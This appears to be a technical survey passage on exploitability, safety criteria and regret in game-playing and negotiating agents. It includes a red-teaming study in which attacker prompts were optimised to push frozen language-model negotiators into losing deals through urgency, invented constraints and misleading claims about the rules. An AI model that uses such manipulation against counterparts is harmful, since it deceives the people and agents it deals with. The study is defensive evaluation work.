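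A policy can also become much stronger without becoming much harder to exploit. Ding (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning*, froze agents trained with six methods to play the video game Street Fighter, then trained exploiters against them on each side of the screen. The exploiters won 88% to 100% of games, and at least 90% in eleven of the twelve tests. A policy with no weakness would have held them to about 50%.

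The strongest agents came from *league training*, which builds a large population of agents and trains some of them to exploit the others. On the Elo scale used to rank chess players, the best league agents scored 1682 on the left side and 1503 on the right, compared with 1082 and 1164 for agents from the simplest two-player method, in which both sides learn independently. Yet agents trained to exploit them won 94% of games against the league agents on both sides, compared with 96% and 91% against the simpler agents. Human testers also beat the trained agents fairly consistently by combining a defensive posture with well-timed low kicks.

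### Exploiters against language-model negotiators

Few studies have trained opponents to test language models that negotiate. *Are LLM Agents Exploitable Negotiators?*, a related 2026 workshop paper, uses auctions, markets and public goods games whose Nash equilibria can be computed. It compares the models' results with the equilibrium and with their results against rational and adversarial opponents. The models conceded too much, gave way to pressure and extreme opening offers, and often reached inefficient outcomes even in simple games.

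The comparison with adversarial opponents is directly relevant to exploitability. The comparison with equilibrium is harder to interpret, because both sides can gain by departing from an equilibrium, as they do when both cooperate in a single round of the prisoner's dilemma.

Wang, Politi and colleagues (2026) come closest to the exploiter procedure in *Profit is the Red Team*. They froze six language models and used a seventh player, also a language model, as the attacker. They repeatedly rewrote the attacker's instructions, rather than training its weights, and kept the versions that earned the highest average profit. In one game, the two sides divided 100 points and each had a private cost of 30, so any deal left them a combined surplus of 40 points. Either side could refuse and get zero.

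| Frozen model | Attacker's surplus before search | Attacker's surplus after search | Frozen model's surplus after search |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.5 | 65.0 | −25.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 21.0 | 64.5 | −24.5 |
| MiniMax-M2.5 | 21.5 | 57.9 | −17.9 |
| GLM-4.6 | 22.0 | 55.3 | −15.3 |
| Kimi-K2 | 21.3 | 42.4 | −2.4 |
| GPT-5.2 | 20.3 | 39.1 | −13.1 |

Before the search, the attacker earned about half the surplus from every model, which looks like fair bargaining. Afterwards, all six models lost money on average, although they could have refused to deal. Kimi-K2 lost much less than GPT-5.2, even though the attacker earned the least surplus from GPT-5.2. For the first five models, the last two columns add up to 40, so those models must have made a deal in every episode. For GPT-5.2 they add up to 26, which fits 13 deals in the 20 test episodes. If so, GPT-5.2 lost about 20 points per deal,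 and its average loss was smaller only because the other seven episodes ended without a deal.

The attackers relied mostly on urgency, invented constraints and misleading claims about the rules. Wang and colleagues then had each model summarise its worst episodes as a short list of rules, which they added to its instructions. Against the same attacker, the models then averaged between 1.6 and 9.3 points, better than a loss but far below the 20 points of an equal split. A defence tuned to one attacker also needs to be tested against a new one. Wang and colleagues report preliminary evidence that the improved models mostly resisted newly optimised attackers, though some needed further rounds of rule-writing.

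Miceli-Barone and colleagues were studying honesty, but their method was very close to exploiter training in both roles. They trained Qwen3-8B as a buyer against a frozen copy of the original model, then did the same for a seller. When the trained side knew the other side's limit, trained buyers lowered the price by about 45% of the available surplus compared with an untrained buyer. Trained sellers raised it by 35% or 47%, depending on the learning algorithm. With the 47% increase, the average price was above the most the buyer was supposed to pay.

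The researchers also repeated the test without written messages, so each side saw only the other's offers. The trained buyer's price advantage almost disappeared. The trained seller still got higher prices, but its deal rate fell from 63% to 2.5%. The frozen model was therefore vulnerable largely to the other side's messages, at least when it was the seller.

Training an agent to exploit a fixed opponent can also teach it to cooperate, if cooperating earns the most reward. In *Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models*, Piche, Muqeeth and colleagues (2025) found that agents trained only on their own reward learned to take advantage of GPT-OSS-120B, which was too cooperative when it ran with little reasoning. They then trained other agents with *Advantage Alignment*, a method that reinforces moves that help the partner when the agent has recently done well and discourages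 them when it has done badly. When they froze one of these agents and trained a selfish learner against it, the learner moved towards cooperation rather than exploitation.

In their bargaining games, unlike in the demand game, asking for too much never causes a breakdown. If the two players together ask for more than there is, they divide the items in proportion to their requests. With 10 coins, a player who asks for all 10 gets 6.7 if the other asks for 5. The frozen agent therefore could not deter the learner by refusing a deal, as even-split does, and could only ask for more itself.

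## Two meanings of safety: a guaranteed minimum and a composite score

Finding an exploiter that lowers a policy's payoff to some level doesn't rule out another opponent that would lower it further. Game theorists call a policy *safe* if they can prove a minimum payoff that holds against every possible opponent. Arumugam and colleagues instead use a *safety score*, which is the policy's payoff minus penalties for unwanted behaviour. In the demand game, the accommodating policy is the only one of our three original policies that meets the guarantee, yet it has by far the worst safety score.

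### The most a player can guarantee itself

Powers, Shoham and Vu (2007), in *A general criterion and an algorithmic framework for learning in multi-agent systems*, define the *security value*, the most that a player can guarantee itself, as

security value = max over π of [ min over σ of V(π, σ) ],

where π is the player's own policy, σ is the opponent's, and V is the player's expected payoff. To compute it, we find each policy's lowest payoff against any opponent, then take the highest of these minimums.

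In the demand game, a player who demands 1 always gets 1, because the opponent can demand at most 9. No policy can guarantee more, because an opponent that always demands 9 never leaves more than 1. The security value is therefore 1 out of 10. A negotiator that gives every opponent nine tenths of the total would meet this guarantee.

Most of our policies fall short even of that. The accommodating policy reaches it only because it knows what the opponent will demand. If it had to respond to the opponent's previous demand instead, an opponent could raise its demand by one unit each round, from 1 to 9, and then start again. The policy would ask for 10 minus the last demand, so the two demands would add up to 11 in eight rounds out of nine. The policy would earn 1 unit every nine rounds, or 0.11 per round. The opponent would earn no more than that, so only a hostile or badly confused opponent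 would play this way.

An outside option raises the security value. If the policy's client has a standing offer worth 3 units, the security value becomes 3, because a demand of 3 or more either succeeds or leads to a breakdown, after which the client takes the standing offer. The even-split and hardline policies both reach this value. The accommodating policy no longer does, because it still accepts 2 units from the hard opponent.

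In most real negotiations, either side can refuse any deal. The opponent can therefore limit a policy to its outside option, and the policy can guarantee itself that much by refusing anything worse, so the security value is exactly the outside option. The demand game differs slightly because its rules don't let the opponent claim all 10 units.

In bargaining, this kind of safety means never accepting a deal that is worse than no deal. Powers and colleagues call a player *individually rational* if it considers only outcomes at or above its security value. Language models often accept deals that are worse than no deal, as the six that Wang and colleagues attacked did. *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, a 2026 study of supply contracts, found that more capable models avoided such deals more reliably, but this does not guarantee safety. A short program that blocks any acceptance below the client's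 limit does guarantee it, whatever the opponent writes.

### Three criteria for a learning policy

Since the security value is such a low bar in bargaining, it makes sense to ask for more against opponents that the policy can understand. Powers and Shoham proposed three requirements in 2004 for an algorithm that plays the same game over many rounds. For any small margin ε, its average payoff should reach the following levels:

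- **Targeted optimality:** at least V_BR − ε against every opponent in a chosen class, where V_BR is what the best reply to that opponent earns.
- **Compatibility:** at least V_selfPlay − ε against a copy of itself. V_selfPlay is the player's lowest payoff in any Nash equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates. One equilibrium dominates another if it pays nobody less and somebody more.
- **Safety:** at least V_security − ε against anyone at all.

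If the chosen class is constant demands, targeted optimality requires payoffs close to 8, 5, 3 and 2 against our soft, fair, selfish and hard opponents, so the policy must yield to the hard one. Even-split and hardline each miss the target against three of the four.

Compatibility requires almost nothing in this game. The split (1, 9) is an equilibrium that no other equilibrium dominates, so V_selfPlay is only 1. If two copies of the accommodating policy both open with 2, each responds to the other's last demand, so they both demand 8 next, then 2 again, and so on. Each averages 1 unit per round, which satisfies compatibility even though together they waste 80% of the available units.

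*Near-Optimal Online Egalitarian learning in General Sum Repeated Matrix Games* (2019) gives a stricter version of the criterion, which also requires the average payoffs in self-play to be *Pareto efficient*, meaning that neither side could get more without the other getting less. The two wasteful copies fail this version, but a 9–1 split would pass.

Powers and Shoham also built an algorithm that meets their three criteria for stationary opponents. It starts with an aggressive strategy based on Littman and Stone's Bully and monitors the opponent's responses. If the opponent's play looks stationary, the algorithm switches to the best reply. Whenever its average payoff drops too far below the security value, it plays the maximin strategy until the average recovers. The same fallback would protect the accommodating policy against the opponent that keeps raising its demand, because the policy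 could demand 1 for a while, which it is sure to get.

In a large collection of test games, this algorithm earned more than rival algorithms did against every type of opponent except copies of itself. But it always yielded to the researchers' version of Bully, which let Bully take the better outcome in games like chicken. A policy can therefore meet all three criteria and still let an aggressive opponent take most of the gains. The researchers describe formal requirements, including their own, as baseline guarantees.

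The guarantees also hold only after many rounds. The number of rounds that the proof requires grows in proportion to (*b*/ε)³/δ, where *b* is the range of possible payoffs, ε is the margin and δ is the accepted probability of failure, so halving ε multiplies the number of rounds by eight. The researchers' tests ran for 200,000 rounds and scored the last 20,000. By contrast, the demand game in the SEPO study lasts four rounds, and a used-car sale happens once.

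### Trading safety for profit in zero-sum games

In a two-player zero-sum game, the security value equals the value of the game, so the guarantee is much stronger. An equilibrium policy achieves it, but makes little use of an opponent's mistakes. McCracken and Bowling (2004), in *Safe Strategies for Agent Modelling in Games*, introduced a way to give up a limited amount of safety in return for profit. A policy π is *ε-safe* if

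V(π, *a*) ≥ *r*\* − ε for every move *a* of the opponent,

where *r*\* is the value of the game. A 0-safe policy never expects less than the value, and a larger ε allows more policies.

Consider again the rock-paper-scissors player who chooses rock half the time and the other two moves a quarter of the time each. Playing paper every time earns 0.25 per round against this player, but loses 1 per round if the player switches to scissors. With ε = 0.2, there are at least two ways to compromise:

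| Policy | Rock / paper / scissors | Earns against the rock-heavy player | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal odds | 33% / 33% / 33% | 0 | 0 |
| Always paper one time in five, otherwise equal odds | 27% / 47% / 27% | 0.05 | −0.2 |
| Move 20 percentage points from scissors to paper | 33% / 53% / 13% | 0.10 | −0.2 |
| Always paper | 0% / 100% / 0% | 0.25 | −1 |

Both compromise policies risk the same loss, but the one in the third row earns twice as much as the one in the second. Simply mixing a safe policy with the best reply therefore makes poor use of the allowed loss.

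If ε is fixed, an opponent can collect that amount in every round. McCracken and Bowling's algorithm therefore raises ε when the policy earns more than the value of the game and lowers it when the policy earns less, so the policy mostly risks what it has already won. The algorithm also adds a small allowance to ε each round, which they set to β/*t* in round *t*, where β is the difference between the value of the game and the worst possible payoff. In rock-paper-scissors β is 1, so over 1,000 rounds the total expected loss can't exceed 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/1000, or about 7.5 points. Over a match of that length, the programs in the study by Lanctot and colleagues lost an average of 316 points to whichever opponent in the pool beat them by the most.

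The protection did little to lower scores. McCracken and Bowling applied the algorithm to 24 programs from a rock-paper-scissors competition, each of which tried to predict its opponent. In a full tournament, fifteen programs scored significantly more with the algorithm than without it. Four scored less, but none of those drops was statistically significant. Five of the original programs had negative totals, but all 24 had positive totals with the algorithm.

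### Certifying a policy before playing it

Li and Huang (2026), in *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, check each policy after building it. Their agent plays Leduc hold'em, a small form of poker, and starts from an equilibrium strategy. It counts how often the opponent takes each action in each kind of situation, and treats a frequency as a weakness only when the statistics clearly separate it from equilibrium play. It then solves a modified game in which the opponent shows those weaknesses with some probability and otherwise plays as well as it can. Before using the resulting policy, the agent computes a *certificate*,

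B(π) = max over σ of *u*_opp(π, σ) − *v*_opp,

where *u*_opp is the opponent's winnings and *v*_opp is what the opponent would win in equilibrium. This is the policy's exploitability, computed exactly by searching the whole game. If it exceeds a budget, here 0.15 chips per hand, the agent discards the policy and tries a more cautious one.

The certificate doesn't depend on the agent's beliefs about its opponent. If those beliefs are wrong, the policy may earn less than predicted, but its expected loss still can't exceed the budget.

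Li and Huang compared several methods against 24 scripted opponents:

| Method | Average gain per hand | Most that an opponent could win per hand |
|---|---|---|
| Best reply to the opponent's true strategy | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best reply to the estimated strategy half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
| Certified policy | 0.209 | 0.15 |

The simple mixture gained slightly more than the certified policy, but its possible losses were almost 14 times as large. As in rock-paper-scissors, mixing in the full best reply was an inefficient way to take risks. Both methods gained far less than the best reply to the true strategy. The need to learn about the opponent presumably explains more of that gap than the budget does.

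In another test, an opponent recomputed its best reply whenever the agent changed its policy. The agent's worst expected loss on any hand was 0.063 chips, exactly the limit in its certificate at that point. Without a budget, the same system lost 1.79 chips per hand.

An agent can also lose money while gathering information. *Safe Observation Capacity for Opponent Exploitation under Showdown Censoring* (2026) applies the same kind of floor to every policy the agent plays, including those it plays only to learn how the opponent reacts. The floor is the payoff that a reference policy guarantees, minus a fixed allowance.

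### Why these guarantees weaken in bargaining

Li and Huang's proof requires a zero-sum game, because otherwise a limit on the opponent's winnings doesn't limit the policy's losses. In bargaining, the opponent that earns the most from a policy may not be the one that harms it the most, so a certificate has to be computed by minimising the policy's own payoff over possible opponents.

Damer and Gini (2017), in *Safely Using Predictions in General-Sum Normal Form Games*, extend ε-safety to general-sum games by replacing the value of the game with the security value. They warn that this fails when the opponent has a move that hurts the policy whatever the policy does. Every policy then has the same minimum payoff, so the requirement excludes none of them. For example, if the demand game allowed a demand of 10, the security value would be zero and every policy would count as safe. In an ordinary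 negotiation, the opponent can do much the same by walking away, so the guarantee can exclude only deals worse than the outside option.

Ganzfried (2022), in *Safe Equilibrium*, objects that the maximin strategy assumes an opponent will hurt us even if it also hurts itself. In his version of chicken, where each driver loses 10 points in a crash, the maximin strategy is always to swerve. He proposes assuming that the opponent is hostile with some probability ε and otherwise plays its best reply. For even-split, the best-replying opponent demands 5 and the hostile one causes a breakdown, so the policy's expected payoff is 5 × (1 − ε). That is more than the guaranteed 1 unit if fewer than 80% of opponents are hostile. If the other opponents do adapt to the policy, only a very pessimistic client would prefer the guarantee.

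The selfish and hostile opponents therefore need separate tests. Damer and Gini evaluate their strategies against both and against the opponent they predict. They use a weight to balance results against the predicted and selfish opponents, but treat the worst case as a constraint that every strategy must satisfy.

This kind of certificate is also impossible in practice for language models. Li and Huang can search all of Leduc hold'em, which has 288 distinct decision situations, but nobody can search everything a counterpart might write to a language model.

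### How the SEPO study defines its safety score

The SEPO study doesn't try to prove a minimum. Its safety score is

J = *u* − λe·*e* − λc·*c* − λx·*x*.

- *u* is the policy's mean payoff against the training pool.
- *e* is the exploitation score, for which the published figures match the gap between the opponent's payoff and the policy's own.
- *c* is *collusion risk*, the rate at which the policy coordinates with a collusive partner in a harmful way.
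- *x* is *outside harm*, a cost that the study assigns to parties beyond the two players. In the prisoner's dilemma it is the shortfall from the best joint outcome, in auctions it is inefficient allocation, and in negotiation it is the breakdown rate.

The three λs are weights, which the researchers set separately for each game:

| Game | λe (exploitation) | λc (collusion) | λx (outside harm) |
|---|---|---|---|
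| Prisoner's dilemma | 2.4 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Auction | 1.2 | 1.0 | 1.8 |
| Negotiation v1 and v2 | 3.0 | 2.0 in training, 1.0 in evaluation | 1.8 |
| Kuhn poker | 1.5 | 0 | 0 |

Breakdowns are an odd measure of harm to outsiders, because only the two negotiators lose when they fail to divide 10 units. The policy's share of that loss already lowers *u*, so the score counts each breakdown twice. Collusion could well harm outsiders, but Arumugam and colleagues do not define it for negotiation.

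The researchers also halved the collusion weight for evaluation, so they judged the negotiation models by a different objective from the one they used in training.

It is also unclear whether the penalties influenced training. As in the training by Bergemann and colleagues, the method compares each attempt's score with the average of its group. Suppose two attempts earn 3 and 5 and both receive a penalty of 9. Their scores are −6 and −4, the average is −5, and the second attempt is one point above average, as it would be without the penalty. Arumugam and colleagues recognise this problem and state that they compute exploitation separately for each attempt. But the algorithm in their paper computes one penalty per training opponent and subtracts it from every attempt's score. If their code does the same, the models learned from payoff alone.

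### Trying to rebuild the published scores

One published score follows exactly from the formula. After both stages of training, Gemma had a payoff of 2.745 in the prisoner's dilemma, an exploitation score of 0.703 and an outside harm of 0.159:

2.745 − 2.4 × 0.703 − 1.8 × 0.159 = 0.772.

This is the score in the study's table, so the collusion penalty must have been about zero. The study doesn't print a collusion column, but we can calculate the penalty that the formula implies for other rows by subtracting the printed score from the rest of the formula. The result should lie between 0 and 1, since *c* is a rate and its evaluation weight is at most 1.

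| Game | Model | Score before collusion | Printed score | Implied collusion penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Gemma, both stages | +0.77 | +0.77 | 0.00 |
| Prisoner's dilemma | Qwen, untrained | −10.62 | −13.11 | 2.49 |
| Auction | Gemma, both stages | +0.35 | −0.90 | 1.25 |
| Negotiation v1 | Qwen, untrained | −4.68 | −4.98 | 0.30 |
| Negotiation v1 | Qwen, imitation only | −5.28 | −3.20 | −2.08 |
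| Negotiation v1 | Qwen, both stages | +1.09 | −0.74 | 1.83 |
| Negotiation v2 | Gemma, imitation only | −12.05 | −2.77 | −9.28 |
| Negotiation v2 | Gemma, both stages | +9.43 | +2.19 | 7.24 |

Only two of these eight penalties are possible. For Qwen after imitation on v1, the score before the collusion penalty is 1.75 − 3 × 2.00 − 1.8 × 0.57 = −5.28. The printed score is higher, so the penalty would have to raise the score.

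Rescaling could explain part of the discrepancy. If the researchers multiplied exploitation by 0.6, the scale they describe for training, before weighting it, Qwen's three implied penalties on v1 become 2.10, 0.32 and 1.83. None is negative any more, but two are still too large.

Kuhn poker gives the clearest check of the published safety scores against the formula. Its weights for collusion and outside harm are zero, so a missing collusion column can't explain a mismatch. After imitation, Gemma's payoff and exploitation score were both 0.000, so its safety score should be zero on any scale, but the published score is −0.931. After the full training, the score should be +0.249, but the published score is −0.379. The published scores seem to include something that the formula leaves out.

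Even the signs of the scores are unreliable. The printed columns imply positive scores for trained Qwen on v1 and trained Gemma in the auction, but both published scores are negative. Arumugam and colleagues write that all versions of Gemma scored below zero in the prisoner's dilemma, at −0.297 before training and −0.048 after imitation. Their table for the same game has +0.761 and +0.455, so both the signs and the order are reversed. They also call Gemma's +2.19 on v2 the only positive result in the study, although that table contains three others.

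### Scoring the demand game

We can apply the formula to our own policies, where we know every number. The payoff and breakdown rate come from play against all four fixed opponents, and exploitation is the gap against the selfish and hard ones. We multiply payoffs by 0.6, so that an even split is worth 3, and leave out collusion. For the accommodating policy this gives

0.6 × 4.5 − 3.0 × (0.6 × 5.0) − 1.8 × 0 = 2.7 − 9.0 = −6.3.

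The next table adds the policy that yields at random.

| Policy | Scaled payoff | Exploitation penalty | Breakdown penalty | Safety score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accommodating | 2.70 | 9.00 | 0 | −6.3 |
| Yields at random | 2.46 | 5.95 | 0.30 | −3.8 |
| Even-split | 1.50 | 0 | 0.90 | +0.6 |
| Hardline | 1.20 | 0 | 1.35 | −0.15 |

Hardline, which fails to reach a deal with three opponents out of four, scores far better than a policy that makes hard demands unprofitable and earns about twice as much. The order depends on the exploitation weight:

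| λe | Accommodating | Yields at random | Even-split | Hardline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | **+2.70** | +2.16 | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| 0.6 | +0.90 | **+0.97** | +0.60 | −0.15 |
| 0.8 | +0.30 | +0.58 | **+0.60** | −0.15 |
| 1.0 | −0.30 | +0.18 | **+0.60** | −0.15 |
| 3.0 | −6.30 | −3.78 | **+0.60** | −0.15 |

(Bold marks the highest score in each row.)

Among our three original policies, the accommodating policy ranks first if the exploitation weight λe is below 0.7 and last if it is above 0.95. If we add the policy that yields at random, it ranks first when λe is between about 0.53 and 0.79. Every exploitation weight in the SEPO study is at least 1.2, so the accommodating policy ranks last under all of them. The study says that it did not search for the best settings, and it gives no argument for these weights.

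The score's sign is just as arbitrary. Hardline scores −0.15 with scaled payoffs but +0.65 in raw units, because scaling shrinks the payoff and leaves the breakdown rate unchanged. The scaled score also becomes positive if we lower the breakdown weight from 1.8 to 1.5. Paying each player one extra unit per round for taking part would raise every policy's score by 0.6, even if nobody bargained differently. We therefore can't tell from the sign whether a policy is safe or dangerous.

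### Why a positive score guarantees nothing

Even-split has the only positive score in the table, but it gets nothing against any opponent that demands 6 or more. The accommodating policy, which scores −6.3, is the only one of the four that always gets at least the security value of 1. The score averages over a few opponents, so it can't show whether a policy is guaranteed that minimum against every opponent.

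Because the score is a sum, a high payoff can also offset exploitation. With its published payoff of 10.93 and breakdown rate of 0.60 on v2, Gemma would keep a positive score, before collusion is counted, until aggressive opponents led it by almost 3.3 points per round. But an ε-safe policy must keep its expected payoff against the worst opponent above the limit, however much it earns from weak ones.

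A weighted sum can still come with a proof if one of its terms is a worst case. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Opponent-Exploitation Subgame Refinement*, improve a poker strategy during play by maximising

α × (gain against the estimated opponent) + (1 − α) × (gain in the worst case).

They prove that the new strategy's exploitability exceeds that of the best possible revision by at most 2Δ/(1 − (2τ + 1)α), where Δ measures how far the original strategy is from that best revision and τ measures the error in the estimate of the opponent's likely hands. If τ is 0.5, the limit is 2Δ when α is 0 and 4Δ when α is 0.25, and there is no guarantee once α reaches 0.5. A user can therefore see how much protection they give up by choosing a given weight α, which isn't possible with the weights in the SEPO study.

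Zhang and colleagues don't use a composite score, because a single number doesn't show where in a negotiation an agent fails. They report six measures for each model, including the share of surplus it captures, how often it agrees when no deal makes sense, and how often it breaks a hard rule such as its own price limit. For the accommodating policy, a similar report would list a mean payoff of 4.5, a guaranteed minimum of 1, an average gap of 5.0 to aggressive opponents and no breakdowns. Those four numbers would give a client enough information to decide whether to use the policy, which a composite score of −6.3 would not.

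## Regret: how much a better policy would have earned

The accommodating policy's mean payoff of 4.5 units is the most that any policy can get from our four fixed opponents, because it makes the best reply to each of them. *Regret* measures how far a policy falls short of that maximum. If V(π, σ) is what a policy π earns on average against a fixed opponent σ, then

regret(π, σ) = max over π′ of V(π′, σ) − V(π, σ).

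The first row of the table gives the best reply's payoff in one round of the demand game. The other rows give each policy's regret.

| | Soft (2) | Fair (5) | Selfish (7) | Hard (8) | Mean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payoff of the best reply | 8 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 4.5 |
| Regret: accommodating | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Regret: even-split | 3 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2.0 |
| Regret: hardline | 0 | 5 | 3 | 2 | 2.5 |
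| Regret: timid | 6 | 3 | 1 | 0 | 2.5 |

Even-split has more regret against the soft opponent than against the hard one. It earns 5 units from the soft opponent, where a better policy would have earned 8, and nothing from the hard one, where a better policy would have earned 2. Payoffs alone don't show this, because the most a policy can earn varies widely between opponents. Mean regret here is always 4.5 minus the mean payoff, so both means rank the policies in the same order.

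Regret, unlike relative advantage, does not depend on the opponent's payoff. A policy that accepts 2 units from the hard opponent has zero regret although the opponent gets 8, and a policy that refuses has a regret of 2. Minimizing regret against fixed opponents therefore produces a policy that yields to every opponent that insists on a larger share, even if refusing would teach opponents outside the test to ask for less.

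### What the better policy knows

Zero regret is hard to achieve here because the accommodating policy has its opponent's demand available before it moves. Without this information, a policy that plays a single round against one of the four opponents at random can average at most 2.5 units, which is what even-split earns. Always demanding 3 earns 2.25, and every other constant demand earns 2.0 or less. Even-split's regret of 2.0 therefore comes entirely from the lack of information about its opponent, and its regret relative to the best uninformed policy is zero.

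With more rounds, a policy can learn what its opponent demands. Suppose it demands 5 in the first round and then 10 minus the opponent's last demand. Its total regret against our four opponents is 3, 0, 3 and 2 units, all from the first round. Averaged over the opponents, that is 0.5 units per round over four rounds and 0.02 over a hundred.

### External regret and the no-regret property

That policy does well because the opponents never change their demands. For opponents that do change, research on learning mostly uses *external regret*, which compares a policy's earnings with those of the best single action, repeated in every round against the same moves by the opponent. Hartline (2026), in *The Economics of No-Regret Learning Algorithms*, defines it per round as

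external regret = (1/*n*) × [ max over *a* of Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*) − Σ *u*ᵢ(*a*ᵢ) ],

where *n* is the number of rounds, *a*ᵢ is the action that the policy chose in round *i*, and *u*ᵢ(*a*) is what action *a* would have earned in that round.

One opponent raises its demand by one unit each round, from 1 to 9, and then starts again. The policy that responds to the last demand earns 0.11 units per round against it. The best constant demand, 5, would have succeeded in five rounds out of nine and earned 2.78 units per round. The external regret is therefore 2.67 units per round, however long the game lasts.

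A *no-regret* algorithm is one whose average external regret tends to zero as the number of rounds grows, whatever the opponent does. No deterministic algorithm has this property, because an opponent that can predict its next action can make that action earn nothing while the others earn a positive payoff. Over many rounds, the algorithm earns nothing, while at least one fixed action would have earned a lot.

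The algorithm must therefore randomize. One standard method, *exponential weights*, gives each action a weight and picks actions with probability proportional to weight. After each round, it multiplies each action's weight by (1 + ε) raised to the power *u*/*h*, where *u* is what the action earned or would have earned, *h* is the largest possible payoff, and ε controls how fast the algorithm learns. Hartline shows that with *k* actions and a suitable ε, the expected regret per round over *n* rounds is at most 2*h*√(ln *k* / *n*).

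In the demand game *h* and *k* are both 9, so the limit is about 26.7/√*n*. Over four rounds that is 13.3 units, which is more than anyone can earn in a round, so the limit guarantees nothing. It falls to half a unit after about 2,850 rounds. The no-regret property therefore hardly matters to someone selling one car, but it does matter for programs that set prices or bid for advertisements thousands of times.

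### Opponents that react

External regret holds the opponent's past moves fixed, even though a different policy might have led the opponent to move differently. *Policy Regret in Repeated Games* (2018) describes external regret as meaningful when the opponent doesn't react to the player, but as having no natural interpretation when the opponent adapts.

External regret can overstate how much a better policy would have earned when the opponent reacts to the policy's moves. For example, a policy that cooperates with tit-for-tat for eight rounds of the prisoner's dilemma earns 24 points. Tit-for-tat also cooperates in all eight rounds, so if we hold its moves fixed, constant defection would have earned 8 × 5 = 40 points, and the cooperator's external regret is 40 − 24 = 16 points. But no policy can earn those 40 points, because tit-for-tat answers each defection by defecting in the next round.

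Powers and Shoham pointed out that a no-regret requirement of this kind rules out cooperating even with tit-for-tat. With our payoffs, if the opponent's moves are held fixed, cooperating earns 2 points less than defecting in a round where the opponent cooperates and 1 point less in a round where it defects. Average regret can therefore tend to zero only if the policy defects in almost every round. Powers and Shoham attribute the problem to the criterion's origin in games with large populations, where one player's moves barely affect how others play later.

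Arora, Dekel and Tewari (2012), in *Online Bandit Learning against an Adaptive Adversary*, proposed *policy regret*, which includes the opponent's reactions to the alternative. They state it in terms of losses. In terms of payoffs, let *u*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ) be what a player earns in round *t* after choosing the actions *x*₁ to *x*ₜ, with the opponent's reactions to those actions built in. For a player who actually chose *x*₁, *x*₂ and so on, the two kinds of regret over a whole game are:

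external regret = max over *y* of Σ *u*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ₋₁, *y*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

policy regret = max over *y* of Σ *u*ₜ(*y*, …, *y*) − Σ *u*ₜ(*x*₁, …, *x*ₜ)

In the first formula, the opponent reacts to the original actions while the player secretly plays *y*. In the second, the player really plays *y* from the start. Against tit-for-tat over eight rounds, the results are:

| Policy | Earned | Best constant action, moves held fixed | External regret | Best constant action, replayed | Policy regret |
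|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always cooperate | 24 | 40 | 16 | 24 | 0 |
| Always defect | 12 | 12 | 0 | 24 | 12 |
| Cooperate, defect in round 8 | 26 | 40 | 14 | 24 | −2 |

The steady defector has no external regret because its own play made tit-for-tat defect, which lowered the alternative's payoff too. Arora and colleagues warn that an algorithm can reach low regret by reducing the payoffs of the policies it is compared with.

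The policy regret in the last row is negative because that policy earns more than either constant action. If we instead compare the policies with every possible sequence of moves, the benchmark rises to 26 and the three policy regrets become 2, 14 and 0. Policy regret is then the payoff of the best reply minus the payoff obtained, which is the definition we began with.

External regret can also be too small. In the demand game, the cautious policy earned 7 units over four rounds against the copycat, which demanded 5, 2, 5 and 8. A constant demand of 5 would have earned 15 against those demands, so the policy's external regret is 8. But if the policy had demanded 5 in every round, the copycat would have too, and the policy would have earned 20. Its policy regret is therefore 13.

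If the opponent is frozen, an evaluator can measure policy regret directly by restarting the opponent and playing the alternative policy from the first move. A log of past negotiations doesn't record how the opponent would have reacted to the alternative, so regret computed from the log alone is external regret.

No learner can guarantee low policy regret against every opponent. Arora and colleagues prove this with an opponent that reacts only to the player's first action. Any algorithm must choose some first action with positive probability, and some opponent punishes that action for the rest of the game. A negotiator who walks out for good after one insulting offer is a mild example of such an opponent.

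A learner can guarantee that its average policy regret per round shrinks toward zero if the opponent remembers only a limited number of rounds, as tit-for-tat does. The learner repeats each action for a block of rounds longer than the opponent's memory and treats the block's average payoff as a single observation. If an algorithm's external regret grows in proportion to √*T* over *T* rounds, its policy regret after this change grows in proportion to *T*^(2/3). Cutting average policy regret to a tenth then takes a thousand times as many rounds, compared with a hundred times for the original algorithm's average external regret.

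### How an opponent can exploit a no-regret learner

The no-regret property may not fully protect a negotiating agent that adapts as it plays. In *Strategizing against No-regret Learners*, Deng, Schneider and Sivan (2019) studied how much an opponent can earn when it knows it is facing a no-regret learner. Their benchmark is the *Stackelberg value*, the most one side can earn by committing to a fixed, possibly randomized, strategy when the other side makes its best reply.

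Under mild assumptions, the opponent can always get very close to this value by playing that strategy in every round until the learner finds the best reply. In the demand game, the strategy is to demand 9. The learner's best reply is to demand 1, so the opponent gets 9 of the 10 units in almost every round while the learner's average regret tends to zero.

In some games, the opponent can earn even more than the Stackelberg value by changing its play over time. Deng and colleagues give the following example, here with 0.1 in place of a small constant. The opponent chooses the row and the learner chooses the column, with the opponent's payoff listed first.

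| | Left | Middle | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top | 0 / 0.1 | −2 / −1 | −2 / 0 |
| Bottom | 0 / −1 | −2 / 1 | 2 / 0 |

The Stackelberg value is zero. If the opponent commits to playing Bottom more than half the time, the learner's best reply is Middle, and the opponent loses 2 points per round. If it plays Bottom half the time or less, no column gives the opponent more than zero on average.

Now suppose the learner always picks the column that would have earned the most so far. The opponent plays Top for 100 rounds and then Bottom for 100 rounds.

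| Rounds | Opponent | Learner | Opponent earns | Learner earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–100 | Top | Left | 0 | +10 |
| 101–110 | Bottom | Left | 0 | −10 |
| 111–200 | Bottom | Right | +180 | 0 |

The opponent averages 0.9 points per round, and the learner's total is zero. The learner's external regret is also zero, because always playing Middle or always playing Right would have earned zero, and always playing Left would have lost 90 points. Exponential weights and several other common no-regret algorithms behave much like this learner, except that they switch columns gradually.

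The learner's mistake was avoiding Middle in the last 90 rounds, when Middle would have earned a point each time. It did so because that column's total was still negative from the first half of the game. *Swap regret* detects this mistake by measuring how much the learner would have gained if, for each action, it had replaced that action in every round where it was played with the best substitute for those rounds. Replacing Right with Middle gains 90 points, so the swap regret is 90.

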